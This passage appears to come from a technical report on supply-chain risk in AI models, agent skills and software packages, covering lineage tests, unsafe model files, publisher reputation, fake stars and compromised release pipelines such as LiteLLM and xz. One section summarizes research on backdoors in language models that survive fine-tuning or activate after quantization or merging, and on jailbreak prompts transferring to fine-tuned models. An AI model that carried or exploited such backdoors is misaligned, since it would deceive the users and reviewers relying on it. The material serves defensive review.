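The score is high when *m* has improved on exactly one task, which is the expected result of one round of fine-tuning. In a hypothetical family, somebody fine-tunes a base model on mathematics and then fine-tunes the result on translation.

| Proposed parent → child | Change in mathematics | Change in translation | Score |
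|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics model → translation model | 0 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| Base model → translation model | +0.6 | +0.8 | 0.2 |
| Translation model → mathematics model | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The correct link scores highest. The link to the base model scores lower because that model is a grandparent, two tasks away, and the reversed link gets a negative score.

The researchers built 25 trees, most with seven models, from three base models and seven tasks. They also tried a simpler variant, TRACE-Set, which estimates all the tasks in each model's history and looks for a parent with exactly one task fewer. The table shows how often each method identified the right parent when it was given the original model.

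| Method | With the actual training examples | With similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Set | 83.7% | 50.0% |
| TRACE-Edge | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Tree based on agreement | 62.0% | 50.7% |
| Always naming the original model | 31.7% | 31.7% |

A reviewer will rarely have the training examples, so the right-hand column is more realistic, but its results are not good enough to settle a dispute. For trees that began with Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE-Edge was right only 23.3% of the time with similar examples, which is worse than always naming the original model. When it also had to identify the original model from similar examples, it failed on every nine-model tree and on every tree whose tasks all involved summarization.

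The method also assumes that the reviewer has every model in the family and knows all the tasks, and that each step involves one task. It excludes merges. These conditions are a better fit for a company that has outsourced its fine-tuning than for a public registry.

For models that anyone can download, comparing weights is simpler than testing behaviour. Ogawa and colleagues recovered every link in every tree by measuring the distance between the models' weights, but this did not show which of two linked models descended from the other. An earlier method, MoTHer, also estimates that direction from the weights. A reviewer who has the files should therefore compare the weights first and keep the behavioural tests for models available only as an online service.

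### Following the fine-tuning path

A third method uses both weights and behaviour. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, begin by building an artificial model from the difference between parent and child:

*θ*ₑ = *θ*₀ + *θ*ₚ − *θ*꜀

Here *θ*ₚ and *θ*꜀ are the weights of the supposed parent and child, and *θ*₀ are the weights the parent started training from. The artificial model represents what the child changed or forgot. If the child descends from the parent, the child's behaviour and the artificial model's behaviour should together account for the parent's. A small neural network, trained on pairs with a known relationship, turns the models' responses into lists of numbers and scores the match.

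In one family of image classifiers, parents typically scored 0.83–0.88, grandparents 0.54–0.57, great-grandparents 0.39–0.45 and unrelated models below 0.2. One threshold can therefore separate related models from unrelated ones, and a higher one can separate parents from older ancestors.

The method recognised 97% of related pairs in a Llama 3.1 family and 99% in a Qwen 2.5 family, and wrongly linked 1–2% of unrelated pairs. It also did well against false claims of parentage, such as presenting a model's grandparent as its parent. These figures look better than those of the other two methods, but the tests differ and this method needs far more information: the weights of both models, the parent's starting weights and labelled pairs for training.

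Distillation makes a model's descent harder to detect because the new model inherits no weights. In one experiment, image classifiers with about 90% accuracy were distilled into new models. A method for detecting descent still recognised 76% of the distilled models that kept 65% accuracy, but only 36% of those with 49%. Removing a large share of a model's weights also hides its descent, but usually damages the model.

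### Unsafe files and how far they spread

Knowing a model's parent helps a reviewer only if the parent's problem can pass to the child. An unsafe file format is the easiest problem to check. A pickle file can run code because of its format rather than the model's weights, so a fine-tuned model doesn't inherit the problem if its developer saves it as safetensors, a format that stores only data. An adapter can still expose its users to the problem because it can't run without its parent's file.

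*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged for code that runs when the model loads, backdoors built into the model's structure, or unsafe operations at run time.

| Where flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 repositories |
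| Web applications on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |
| Declared child models | 136 | 419 children |
| Projects that publish packages | 68 | 185 packages |

Most of the packages are containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. The count covers containers whose projects refer to a flagged model, so some may not include the model itself. Some of the use on GitHub is harmless. For example, the most referenced model is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. But the researchers searched the code of 817 projects for recurring patterns and found none that checked where a model came from before loading it.

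The text classifier distilbert-student has spread by several routes at once. Protect AI flagged it because its file could run code when loaded. It has more than 655,000 downloads, and 449 repositories and 82 web applications refer to it. Five repositories publish containers that include it. It has 24 declared children, and only four of them have moved to safetensors.

Of the 419 children in the study, 43 (10%) are flagged themselves. Protect AI's scans of 1.4 million repositories by April 2025 suggest that it flags about 1% of models, so children of flagged parents seem roughly ten times as likely to be flagged. This estimate is rough because one computer-vision model, YOLO11, accounts for 100 of the children, and the scanner hasn't covered every child.

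An unflagged parent is much less informative than a flagged one. Of the 3,765 flagged models that declare a parent, only 57 have a parent that the scanner also flagged.

### Backdoors and adversarial prompts

A backdoor in the weights makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears and act normally otherwise. Changing the file format doesn't remove it, and fine-tuning may not either. In one experiment in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. The model's accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model with a clean parent, so an ordinary performance test would not have revealed the backdoor.

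Some backdoors survive fine-tuning much better than others. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) compared two kinds of backdoor in models that control robots. After fine-tuning on clean data, one kind still worked 95% of the time in a standard simulation and the other 32%. According to *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), backdoors can even survive distillation. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) found that one poisoned component can contaminate a speech system whose other parts are clean.

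A backdoor can also lie dormant in a parent that passes every test and become active only in the child. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes harmful behaviour that appears only after quantization, so tests of the full-precision model miss it. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) mainly covers backdoors that become active when somebody merges the model with another. It also reports that quantization activated a dormant backdoor, while light fine-tuning left it almost completely inactive.

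These are laboratory attacks, so they don't show how common such models are on public registries. Still, they are a reason why a reviewer should test a model in the form people will run. Knowing the parent can help with this, since Ogawa and colleagues cite a backdoor detector that works less well without the base model's weights.

A model can be vulnerable to adversarial prompts, which get it to ignore its safety training, without anyone having planted the weakness. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, found that prompts developed against a pretrained model work better on models fine-tuned from it than prompts developed against unrelated models do.

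### Safety scores don't carry over

A safety score applies only to the model that was tested, so each new version needs its own test. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much safety scores change along four release lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). A release line is a series of models under one brand name. Later models need not descend from earlier ones, because the developer may have trained each separately.

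The researchers tested three generations of each line on five benchmarks for truthfulness, social bias and safety, with 200 questions per benchmark and three ways of asking. This gave 40 comparisons between one generation and the next. The score changed by 8.0 percentage points on average, up or down. Chance alone would have produced an average change of about 2.2 points. The newer model scored lower in 19 of the 40 comparisons.

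Qwen had some of the largest swings:

| Model | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Social bias (BBQ) | Appropriate refusals (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 42.5% | 40.7% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 51.3% | 65.0% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.7% | 43.0% | 63.7% |

Higher is better in every column. Mistral's truthfulness score, by contrast, stayed between 50.0% and 51.2%. Some of the swings may reflect how the models handled the test format, because the researchers modified four of the benchmarks and allowed only short answers. They also quantized every model, and none had more than 12 billion weights. An old score clearly can't replace a new test, but these limits mean the 8-point figure may not apply elsewhere.

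Fan and colleagues didn't test models fine-tuned by other publishers. There is even less reason to apply the parent model's score to those, since a stranger may have chosen the training data. A useful score is listed with the exact model version and test date.

### When a parent should change a child's place in the queue

A flag on the parent should move the child up only if that kind of problem can reach it.

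| Problem in the parent | When to move the child up | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| File that can run code | The child uses the same format or is an adapter that loads the parent's file | Scan the files that the child actually loads |
| Backdoor in the weights | The child descends from the parent by any route, including distillation | Test the child in the form that people will run, with the known trigger if there is one |
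| Susceptibility to adversarial prompts | The child will read text from strangers | Try the same prompts on the child |
| Poor safety score | Only if the child has no score of its own | Run the benchmark on the child |

When a parent model has a backdoor, an inferred link is enough reason to review the child. If the link is wrong, the reviewer has only checked one extra model. Deleting the child or accusing its publisher would need stronger evidence, preferably from the weights.

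A model shouldn't get a lower risk ranking because it declares a respected base model. Anyone can enter a famous name in the base_model field, and even a true declaration doesn't show what the publisher did to the model afterwards. A provenance test can confirm that a model descends from Llama, but a malicious fine-tuned version of Llama would also pass.

Failure to confirm the declared parent is weak evidence of a lie on its own, because the test by Nikolić and colleagues missed 11–18% of true children even with 3,000 sentences. A confident match with a different parent is more suspicious, especially if that parent is flagged.

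The exception is a re-upload whose files are all identical to the original's. As with copied skills, the reviewer can reuse the verdict on the original, provided the model loads nothing from elsewhere.

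## Publisher record and popularity as signs of risk

A new skill or package often has no earlier release, known source or parent to compare it with, but it always has a publisher. Reviewers can check how old the publisher's account is, what it has released before and how others have received its work. This reputation consists of four kinds of evidence, some of which attackers can fake much more easily than others.

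| Evidence | Why it might predict harm | What it costs to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Account age | Attackers often need new accounts, especially after a ban | Time: an attacker can open an account and leave it unused for months |
| Past conduct | A few publishers release much of the known malware | A clean record comes free with every new account, but a long record of good work takes years |
| Popularity | Among many users, somebody may have noticed a problem | Little: attackers can buy stars and inflate downloads with a script |
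| Endorsement by others | Developers who build on a component have a reason to check it | It varies: fake projects that use the component are easy to create, but real ones are hard to win over |

### Account age and past conduct

Known malicious skills are concentrated among a few publishers. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that investigators of the ClawHavoc campaign traced at least 1,184 malicious ClawHub skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, searched 98,380 skills from two other marketplaces, ran the suspicious ones in a sandbox and confirmed 157 as malicious, 54.1% of which came from a single actor. Once reviewers confirm that a skill is malicious, they should therefore check the same publisher's other skills next.

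A publisher's past conduct helps much less before that first discovery. The twelve ClawHavoc accounts looked like any other new publisher because ClawHub didn't verify identities. Attackers who republish a skill under a new name also start with a clean record.

Removing malware can erase evidence of a publisher's past conduct. Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked between February and May 2026. After its report, OpenClaw banned the accounts and deleted the skills. This protects users, but a reviewer who later comes across the same publisher on another marketplace may find no record of what happened. A public list of removals would give reviewers that record.

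Scanner findings are a weaker sign of a publisher's risk than confirmed malware, because so many publishers have them. An earlier study, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), scanned 31,132 skills by 4,530 authors and found at least one risky pattern in skills by 2,891 of those authors (63.8%).

The share of a publisher's skills with findings may be more useful. Among the 15 most prolific publishers, 13 had findings in 17–34% of their skills, while the other two had them in 56% and 72%. The account with 56% was 68 days old. Either figure is a good reason to read a sample of the publisher's skills, though neither proves malice.

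### A suspicion score for skill authors

Liu and colleagues also gave each author a score based on account age, past conduct and a few profile details, and flagged everyone with at least five points.

| Fact about the author | Points |
|---|---|
| Account less than six months old | 2 |
| No followers and no biography | 2 |
| Fewer than three repositories | 1 |
| Each high-risk skill | 3 |

A skill is high-risk if it has obfuscated code, is confirmed to steal data, or contains code that harvests credentials. A student who opens a GitHub account, leaves the profile empty and publishes one harmless skill would get 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 points and be flagged. But a developer with a ten-year-old account, some followers and plenty of repositories could publish a skill that steals passwords and get only 3 points.

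The score flagged 753 of 5,326 authors, or 14.1%. The study doesn't report how many of them had no high-risk skill, but its other figures imply a maximum. An author without such a skill needs all the other points to reach five, so the account must be less than six months old. Only 584 authors had accounts less than a year old, so at most 584 of the flagged authors had no high-risk skill and at least 169 had one.

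One table in the study lists 1,291 authors with high-risk skills and another lists 71. The second table uses the same definition as the score, but 71 authors are too few to account for the 169. The researchers probably used a broader definition in practice, so the published figures don't show how many honest newcomers the score flagged.

The researchers didn't test whether the flagged authors were malicious. They report that these authors published a disproportionate share of the vulnerable skills, but this is partly because the rule for flagging authors awards points for risky skills. The researchers also reviewed the 87 highest-risk skills by hand and found clear signs of malice in only 23.

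The researchers noticed two groups among the high scorers. Some had accounts 5–12 years old and were probably careless. Others had new accounts, little other activity and many vulnerable skills, and the researchers recommend looking at these more closely. A reviewer could find the second group by looking for new accounts with several serious findings, without giving points for an empty profile.

### The burden on new publishers

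Having a new account is a fairly selective criterion, since only 11% of skill authors had accounts less than a year old and the median account was 8.5 years old. Low social activity is much less selective, since many good programmers don't use GitHub as a social network. More than half of the skill authors had fewer than ten followers, and 57% had no biography.

Some proposed scores penalize newcomers by design, though their lack of a record can also count in their favor. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) defines a trust score with four parts, each between 0 and 1. A new skill with no users gets 0 for community trust, but it would get 1 for its history because it has had no security incidents.

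If a marketplace hides or delays work by newcomers, they get fewer users and take longer to build a record, which keeps their scores low. Several remedies could reduce this burden:

- **Verification.** Liu and colleagues suggest that platforms verify authors. A newcomer could then bring evidence from elsewhere, such as control of a company's web domain. This wouldn't help people who have good reasons to publish anonymously.
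- **Gradual limits.** They also suggest trust that grows with an account's history. Attackers often upload many skills at once, according to *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, so a daily limit for new accounts would inconvenience them more than it would most honest authors. At five skills a day, the largest ClawHavoc account would have needed more than four months to publish its 677 skills. However, the attacker could spread the skills over more accounts unless accounts are hard to get.
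- **Treating missing history as unknown.** A score can leave out evidence that doesn't exist yet instead of counting it as zero.
- **Using newness only to order findings.** A newcomer whose skill raises no findings then faces no delay. If a reviewer reads a flagged skill and finds it harmless, the registry can record that as the start of a good record.

### Popularity and fake stars

Popularity may indicate lower risk because problems in a widely used component have had more chances to be caught, but the evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues found risky patterns in 35.2% of skills from repositories with more than 100 stars, compared with 46.1% of other skills. Kraishan found no correlation between stars and findings among MCP servers, and Seddik found that stars are also a poor guide to which repositories people copy skills from.

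Popularity is also easy to fake. The Stack describes how the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly raised the download count of a backdoored skill to more than 4,000 as a demonstration. ClawHub didn't check whether the same person was downloading the skill repeatedly. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* reports another flaw that let any attacker put a skill first in ClawHub's ranking.

GitHub stars have their own black market, where sellers usually offer them in batches of 50 or 100. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, measured its effects in a study later presented at the ICSE 2026 software engineering conference. Their tool, StarScout, examined GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024:

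1. Find accounts that starred one repository and did almost nothing else.
2. Find groups of at least 50 accounts that starred the same repositories at about the same time. A group must cover at least ten repositories, each with stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days.
3. Keep only repositories that probably ran a campaign. In at least one month, a repository must have gained more than 50 suspected fake stars, and these must make up more than half of that month's stars. They must also make up more than 10% of all its stars.

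The first two steps identified about 6.0 million suspected fake stars, nearly 2% of all stars in the period. Sellers' accounts also star famous projects that never bought stars, probably to look normal, so the third step narrowed the set to 3.81 million stars, 18,617 repositories and 301,000 accounts.

Nobody can check directly whether a star is fake, so the researchers used indirect tests. StarScout found 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign. By January 2025, 90% of the repositories it flagged had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. Judging by their names, most of the deleted repositories were probably malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots.

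Fake-star campaigns grew quickly in 2024. That July, 16.7% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had one. Among the repositories that still existed, AI projects were the largest group after spam and malware.

Fake stars attract few real ones. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, about a fifth of the effect of the same increase in real stars, and the association later became slightly negative. Fake stars are therefore a poor investment for a company that wants lasting attention. But an attacker may need only a few days, and 84% of the repositories with fake-star campaigns were active for less than ten days.

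So far the effect on packages looks small. Only 229 of the repositories were linked to published packages, and about 70% of those 738 packages had no other package depending on them. Agent skills may be more exposed, because several marketplaces send users directly to GitHub repositories. The data ends before skills existed, so it can't show whether sellers have moved into that market.

Account age wouldn't expose many of the fake stars, because the accounts that starred in groups stayed active for about as long as ordinary users who give stars. He et al. suggest that GitHub ignore stars from suspicious accounts and give more weight to stars from developers who use the project. They also helped the security company Socket add an alert for fake-star campaigns, which prompts customers to recheck the component.

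### Endorsement by others

Endorsement differs from popularity because it matters who gives it. An experienced maintainer's decision to accept someone's code, or to depend on it in their own software, means more than a thousand stars from unknown accounts. The maintainer will have extra work, and perhaps some embarrassment, if the code turns out to be bad.

*Trusting code in the wild* (2024) uses network centrality, a measure of how well connected a person is within a network, as a stand-in for the reputation of contributors to Rust packages. *ARMS* (2025) proposes a broader system in which a service collects information about contributors and passes it to the maintainers who decide whether to trust them. The contributor can be a person, a coding agent or a person working through an agent. Agents create a problem that older systems didn't have, because an agent's record may depend on who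 was operating it.

Attackers can fake endorsement by creating groups of accounts that use and praise each other's work. A measure that counts connections is safer if it starts from a set of known developers and gives little weight to groups with few links to them. Even then, being well connected mostly shows that a developer is established, because honest and hostile newcomers both start with few connections.

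### Why SourceRank looked better than it was

Libraries.io, a site that collects data on open-source projects, gives software packages a score called SourceRank, which adds up 18 metrics of popularity, age, maintenance and endorsement. Researchers have used it to select good packages and to judge the ones that language models recommend. *SourceBroken* (Montaruli, Ponta and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could raise each metric.

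| Metrics | Points | How an attacker can get a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic information, repository link, README file | 1 each | Link to somebody else's repository |
| Stars | log₁₀ of the number | Use the same link, or fake accounts |
| Contributors | half of log₁₀ | Use the same link, or fake accounts |
| Several versions, standard version numbers, version 1.0.0 or later, recent release | 1 each | Publish a few harmless releases |
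| At least six months old | 1 | Publish a harmless version and wait |
| Packages that depend on it | twice log₁₀ | Publish many packages that use it |
| Repositories of those packages | log₁₀ | Create a repository for each |
| Subscribers on Libraries.io | half of log₁₀ | Create fake accounts |
| Only test versions, outdated dependencies | −1 each | Avoid both |
| Deprecated, unmaintained | −5 each | Don't declare either |
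| Removed from the registry | −5 | Avoid detection |

The easiest trick is to enter the address of a respected project's repository, since Libraries.io doesn't verify the address. The researchers call this URL confusion. It affects five metrics: basic information, the repository link, the README file, stars and contributors. One malicious package, frexco-pip-requests, linked to the repository of requests, a Python library with more than 50,000 stars and 600 contributors. By the formulas in the table, such a link is worth about 3 + 4.7 + 1.4 = 9.1 points, more than the 7.75 that the average harmless package scored in the researchers' collection of recent uploads.

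That collection covered 80 days of PyPI uploads in late 2024, with 122,398 releases of 48,711 packages. The researchers had scores for 210 malicious packages and 48,456 harmless ones. The 15 malicious packages that used URL confusion scored 10 on average.

To test SourceRank as a detector, the researchers treated packages with low scores as malicious. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) for precision *P* and recall *R*. They first chose the best threshold on MalwareBench, a historical dataset with roughly equal numbers of malicious and harmless packages.

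| Test | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Historical data | 94.5% |
| Recent uploads, same threshold | 3.66% |
| Recent uploads, best possible threshold | 14.87% |
| Recent uploads, same threshold as historical data, with removals filled in | 80% |

SourceRank did so well on the historical dataset because PyPI had already removed the malicious packages, and each had lost five points for its removal. Their average score was −2.09. Without the penalty it would have been about 2.9, close to the 3.46 average of the recent malicious packages. After about five months, Libraries.io had marked only six of the 210 recent packages as removed, although a public malware database already listed 177 of them. SourceRank seemed to work again when the researchers filled in the missing removals, but a score that recognizes malware only after its removal can't warn users while the package is still available.

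Montaruli and colleagues conclude that SourceRank can't reliably separate malicious packages from harmless ones, though it might still be of some use for ordering a queue. Recall can't exceed 100%, so an F1 score of 14.87% implies a precision of at least 0.1487 / (2 − 0.1487), or 8%. Only 0.43% of the packages were malicious, so the lowest-scoring packages were at least 18 times as likely to be malicious as the average package. Much of this difference probably reflects newness, because the collection also included updates to well-established packages. An attacker who knew about the ranking could also avoid a low score with a single borrowed link.

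### Where publisher features improved detection

Facts about publishers have worked better when added to code analysis. In *A Machine Learning-Based Approach For Detecting Malicious PyPI Packages*, Samaana, Costa and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on 138 malicious packages and 5,193 popular ones. It found 67% of the malicious packages using only the text of suspicious lines of code, and 82% with seven more features, including whether the package had a valid homepage and author's e-mail address. Precision was 96% in both cases.

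The e-mail feature was among the more useful. About 87% of harmless packages had a valid address, compared with 46% of malicious ones. But the researchers added the publisher details at the same time as facts about code and files, so the improvement can't be credited to the publisher details alone. Popular projects also tend to have tidier records than ordinary ones. On a separate test with 397 ordinary packages, the detector raised no false alarms, but it missed 38 of 143 malicious packages. Those 38 were copies of popular packages with harmful code added.

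Detectors of lookalike names provide more direct evidence. *ConfuGuard* (2025) compares names but also uses metadata, including information about maintainers and versions. *AgentGuard* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that *ConfuGuard*'s 15 rules reduced the false-positive rate from 80% to 28%. One rule checks for well-known maintainers, who are unlikely to impersonate someone else's package. Li and colleagues reduced false positives further by also comparing the package's contents with those of the package it resembles.

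These gains may not last if attackers adapt. *A Large-scale Fine-grained Analysis of Packages in Open-Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) found that malicious packages tend to have shorter descriptions and fewer authors, and to lack web addresses. It warns that attackers can change these details once they learn that a detector uses them.

MeMPtec, an earlier detector that Li and colleagues describe, accounts for this by dividing metadata into features that are easy to manipulate, such as a description, and features that are difficult to manipulate, such as a package's age. In simulated attacks, models that relied on easily manipulated features failed badly, while models that included difficult ones performed much better. But age also penalizes newcomers more than any other feature, so the evidence that is hardest to fake is often the least fair to them.

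### OpenSSF Scorecard and security outcomes

OpenSSF Scorecard measures how a project works rather than how well known its publisher is. It runs up to 18 automated checks on a GitHub repository, such as whether someone reviews code before the project accepts it. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) explains the calculation. Each check gives a score *s* from 0 to 10 and has a weight *w* of 10, 7.5, 5 or 2.5, depending on the risk it addresses. The total is

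score = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

A project that scores 10 on a check with weight 7.5 and 0 on a check with weight 2.5 would get a weighted average of 7.5 for the two. When a check is inconclusive, Scorecard records −1 and doesn't penalize the project. Trust scores could treat newcomers' missing history the same way.

The 2022 study tested whether higher scores went with fewer vulnerabilities and found that they went with more. Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, point out that the study covered only 2,422 packages and had incomplete vulnerability data. They repeated the test on 146,951 npm packages, counted vulnerabilities in each project and its dependencies, and compared projects of similar age, size and popularity.

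This time, projects with above-average scores had about 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities than similar projects with lower scores, against an overall mean of 16.4. They also updated their dependencies sooner, but the difference was tiny. A regression suggested that projects with higher scores replaced vulnerable dependencies faster, while the comparison of similar projects suggested that they were slower. Larger and newer projects seemed to benefit most.

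The link between Scorecard scores and open vulnerabilities may be partly circular, since one of Scorecard's checks looks for unfixed vulnerabilities. Surprisingly, projects with more code review had more known vulnerabilities than similar projects with less, perhaps because more people were looking for them.

The study's main limitation for ranking findings is that it measured accidental flaws and slow maintenance, while a malicious publisher may run a well-maintained project. Low scores are also too common to be suspicious. About 87% of the projects got 0 for maintenance, which requires a project to be active and at least 90 days old, and 86% got 0 for protecting their main line of code from unauthorized changes. A reviewer can use Scorecard to judge whether a project is likely to fix a flaw, but needs other evidence to judge whether someone put it there on purpose.

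## Why a trusted publisher can still deliver a harmful release

A publisher with a long, clean record is less likely than a stranger to have written malware, so it seems reasonable to trust that publisher's next release too. But the step from trusting a publisher to trusting a release depends on five premises:

1. The publisher controls the account that released the component.
2. A publisher who behaved well before will behave well again.
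3. If a release came from the project's own pipeline (the workflow that builds and publishes it), the project intended it.
4. Approval of one thing is a good reason to trust whatever comes with it.
5. The content that somebody checked is the content that will run.

Each of these premises has failed since the start of 2024, either in a real attack or in a public demonstration. Such failures are rare compared with the number of releases, but they aren't random, because attackers gain most from components that many people already trust.

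### Premise 1: the publisher controls the account

On 24 March 2026 an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an AI gateway, to PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attacker bypassed the project's usual workflow by uploading them directly. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, long enough for them to do serious damage. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock later linked a 153 GB archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains.

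The attacker got in through another trusted project, a security scanner called Trivy that LiteLLM ran in its build workflow. An official advisory, which Openwall (2026) reproduces, traces the attack to an API token that leaked through Trivy. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that a group called TeamPCP had used one of Trivy's service accounts to release a poisoned version of the scanner five days earlier.

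Attackers can also use stolen accounts to suppress warnings. FutureSearch, which first reported the litellm malware to PyPI, writes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI* (2026) that the owner's account closed the public GitHub report as "not planned" while hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attacker very likely had full control of the owner's accounts. The axios attacker deleted reports in a similar way. A reviewer who suspects a release therefore can't rely on a reassuring reply from the maintainer's account.

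Almost everything about LiteLLM's publisher would have made the release look less risky, since the account, name, popularity and good record were all genuine. The no-downgrade rule would not have raised an alert either, because LiteLLM had no attestations before the attack.

Comparing the package with its source code would have helped. LiteLLM says nobody pushed malicious code to the project's main branch, so the malware was in the PyPI files but not in the public source. After the attack, the company ran this comparison on earlier releases and listed 20 PyPI packages and 20 container images, all of which matched their source. The company was checking its own work, but the result suggests the comparison would rarely raise a false alarm on this project.

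### Premise 2: past conduct predicts the next release

A publisher can also turn hostile without being compromised. postmark-mcp was an MCP server on npm that let agents send e-mail through the commercial service Postmark. In September 2025 the security firm Koi reported that 15 versions had worked as described, but that version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a hidden copy of every e-mail to an outside address. Postmark had nothing to do with the package. The publisher had copied the company's open-source server from GitHub and released it on npm under the same name.

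The clean versions would have lowered the alarm, although the publisher released them within a few days. A simple statistical estimate shows why a count of clean releases can mislead. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next release is harmful after *n* harmless ones is

1 / (*n* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next release is harmful as 1/(n + 2) after n clean releases, which gives about 6% after 15 and 1% after 98. But the rule assumes that every release carries the same unknown risk. If a publisher is waiting to gain users before attacking, the risk rises as the record improves. A publisher can also inflate the count by releasing 15 versions in an afternoon.

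Checking whether the npm account had any connection to Postmark would have helped with postmark-mcp. So would comparing version 1.0.16 with the version before it, which would have shown a new e-mail recipient that no user had asked for.

The backdoor in xz, a compression library in most Linux systems, is a harder case because its publisher had a much better record. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began submitting useful code in 2021, gained the original maintainer's trust and became a co-maintainer. In early 2024, Jia Tan released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 with a hidden backdoor that could have given its makers access to many servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it that March while investigating why remote logins had become slightly slower.

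It is not publicly known who ran the account or whether they planned the attack from the start. Either way, a ranking based on reputation would have put these releases near the bottom of the queue.

Here too there was a clue in the source code, since a script that activated the backdoor was in the release archives but not in the public repository. However, such archives normally contain some generated files that the repository lacks, so a reviewer comparing the two would have had to notice one harmful difference among several harmless ones. The rest of the backdoor was in the repository itself, disguised as test data, so the comparison would not have revealed it.

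### Premise 3: the project intended what its pipeline released

In December 2024 attackers published four malicious versions of ultralytics, a computer-vision library. Santos-Grueiro notes that versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 came through the project's own workflow, while the attackers uploaded 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 with an API token that the project hadn't revoked.

The no-downgrade rule flags only the two later versions, which lacked the usual attestations. The two earlier versions had valid attestations, which would have made them seem less risky. Those attestations also helped investigators by identifying the workflow and the exact source code it was supposed to have used. The malicious code wasn't in that source, so comparing the published packages with it would have exposed the addition.

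In the census of npm malware advisories, Santos-Grueiro found 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had published through each project's own trusted publisher. The rule flags none of them. They make up 2.8% of the 4,229 malicious versions in the census, so most attackers have not needed a project's pipeline. The 2.8% share will probably grow as registries and maintainers block token-based uploads.

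The second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026, suggests how a trusted publisher might still deliver a harmful release. The project had tightened its release process considerably after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German news report, releases went through a private repository and trusted publishers, the project signed its container images, and only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. But LiteLLM (2026) writes that on 21 October its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

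The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarizes the project's analysis of what went wrong:

- In May somebody committed a file containing the master key to an experimental LiteLLM service to a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked that one.
- On 10 October the attacker used the key to obtain a GitHub token belonging to the organization's owner, and later got the tokens of two engineers.
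- In the week of the attack, the team had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

(The project's first statements gave a different account of the theft, which some news reports still repeat. LiteLLM has since corrected it.)

The approval step was meant to ensure that two people agreed to each release, but it could only check that two accounts had approved it. The hijacked pipeline then took its code from Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm, which has no hyphen. The Vanguard USA cites an estimate by the security firm Wiz of about 49,000 downloads.

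| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| How they reached PyPI | Direct upload | The project's own pipeline |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Approval by project accounts | None | Yes, with a stolen token |
| Malware in the official source code | No | No |

The evidence of origin would have reduced concern more in October than in March, because the release now had a valid signature and came from a trusted publisher. The no-downgrade rule would probably have given the release the top rank.

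Help Net Security reports that the container image's build records named the lookalike repository as its source, so comparing that source with the previous release's would have shown the change. The official source code for 1.107.0 doesn't contain the malware, so comparing the package with it would have worked in October as well as in March. Waiting one day would also have kept out all three versions.

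Since November, LiteLLM has signed its releases with keyless signatures instead of a stored key. This leaves no key to steal, but a hijacked workflow could still sign a malicious release.

A registry can also be wrong about which pipeline belongs to a project. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a flaw that the security company Bloom Security found in npm's trusted publishing. npm identified a trusted publisher by the name of its GitHub repository and ignored the repository's permanent ID. If a project gave up its repository name and a stranger registered it, as has happened with models and skills, npm could have accepted the stranger's workflow as the project's own without any stolen credentials.

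Bloom counted more than 1,500 vulnerable packages with over 10 million downloads in total. Both figures are Bloom's own, and they describe exposure, not actual attacks. GitHub released a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported the problem.

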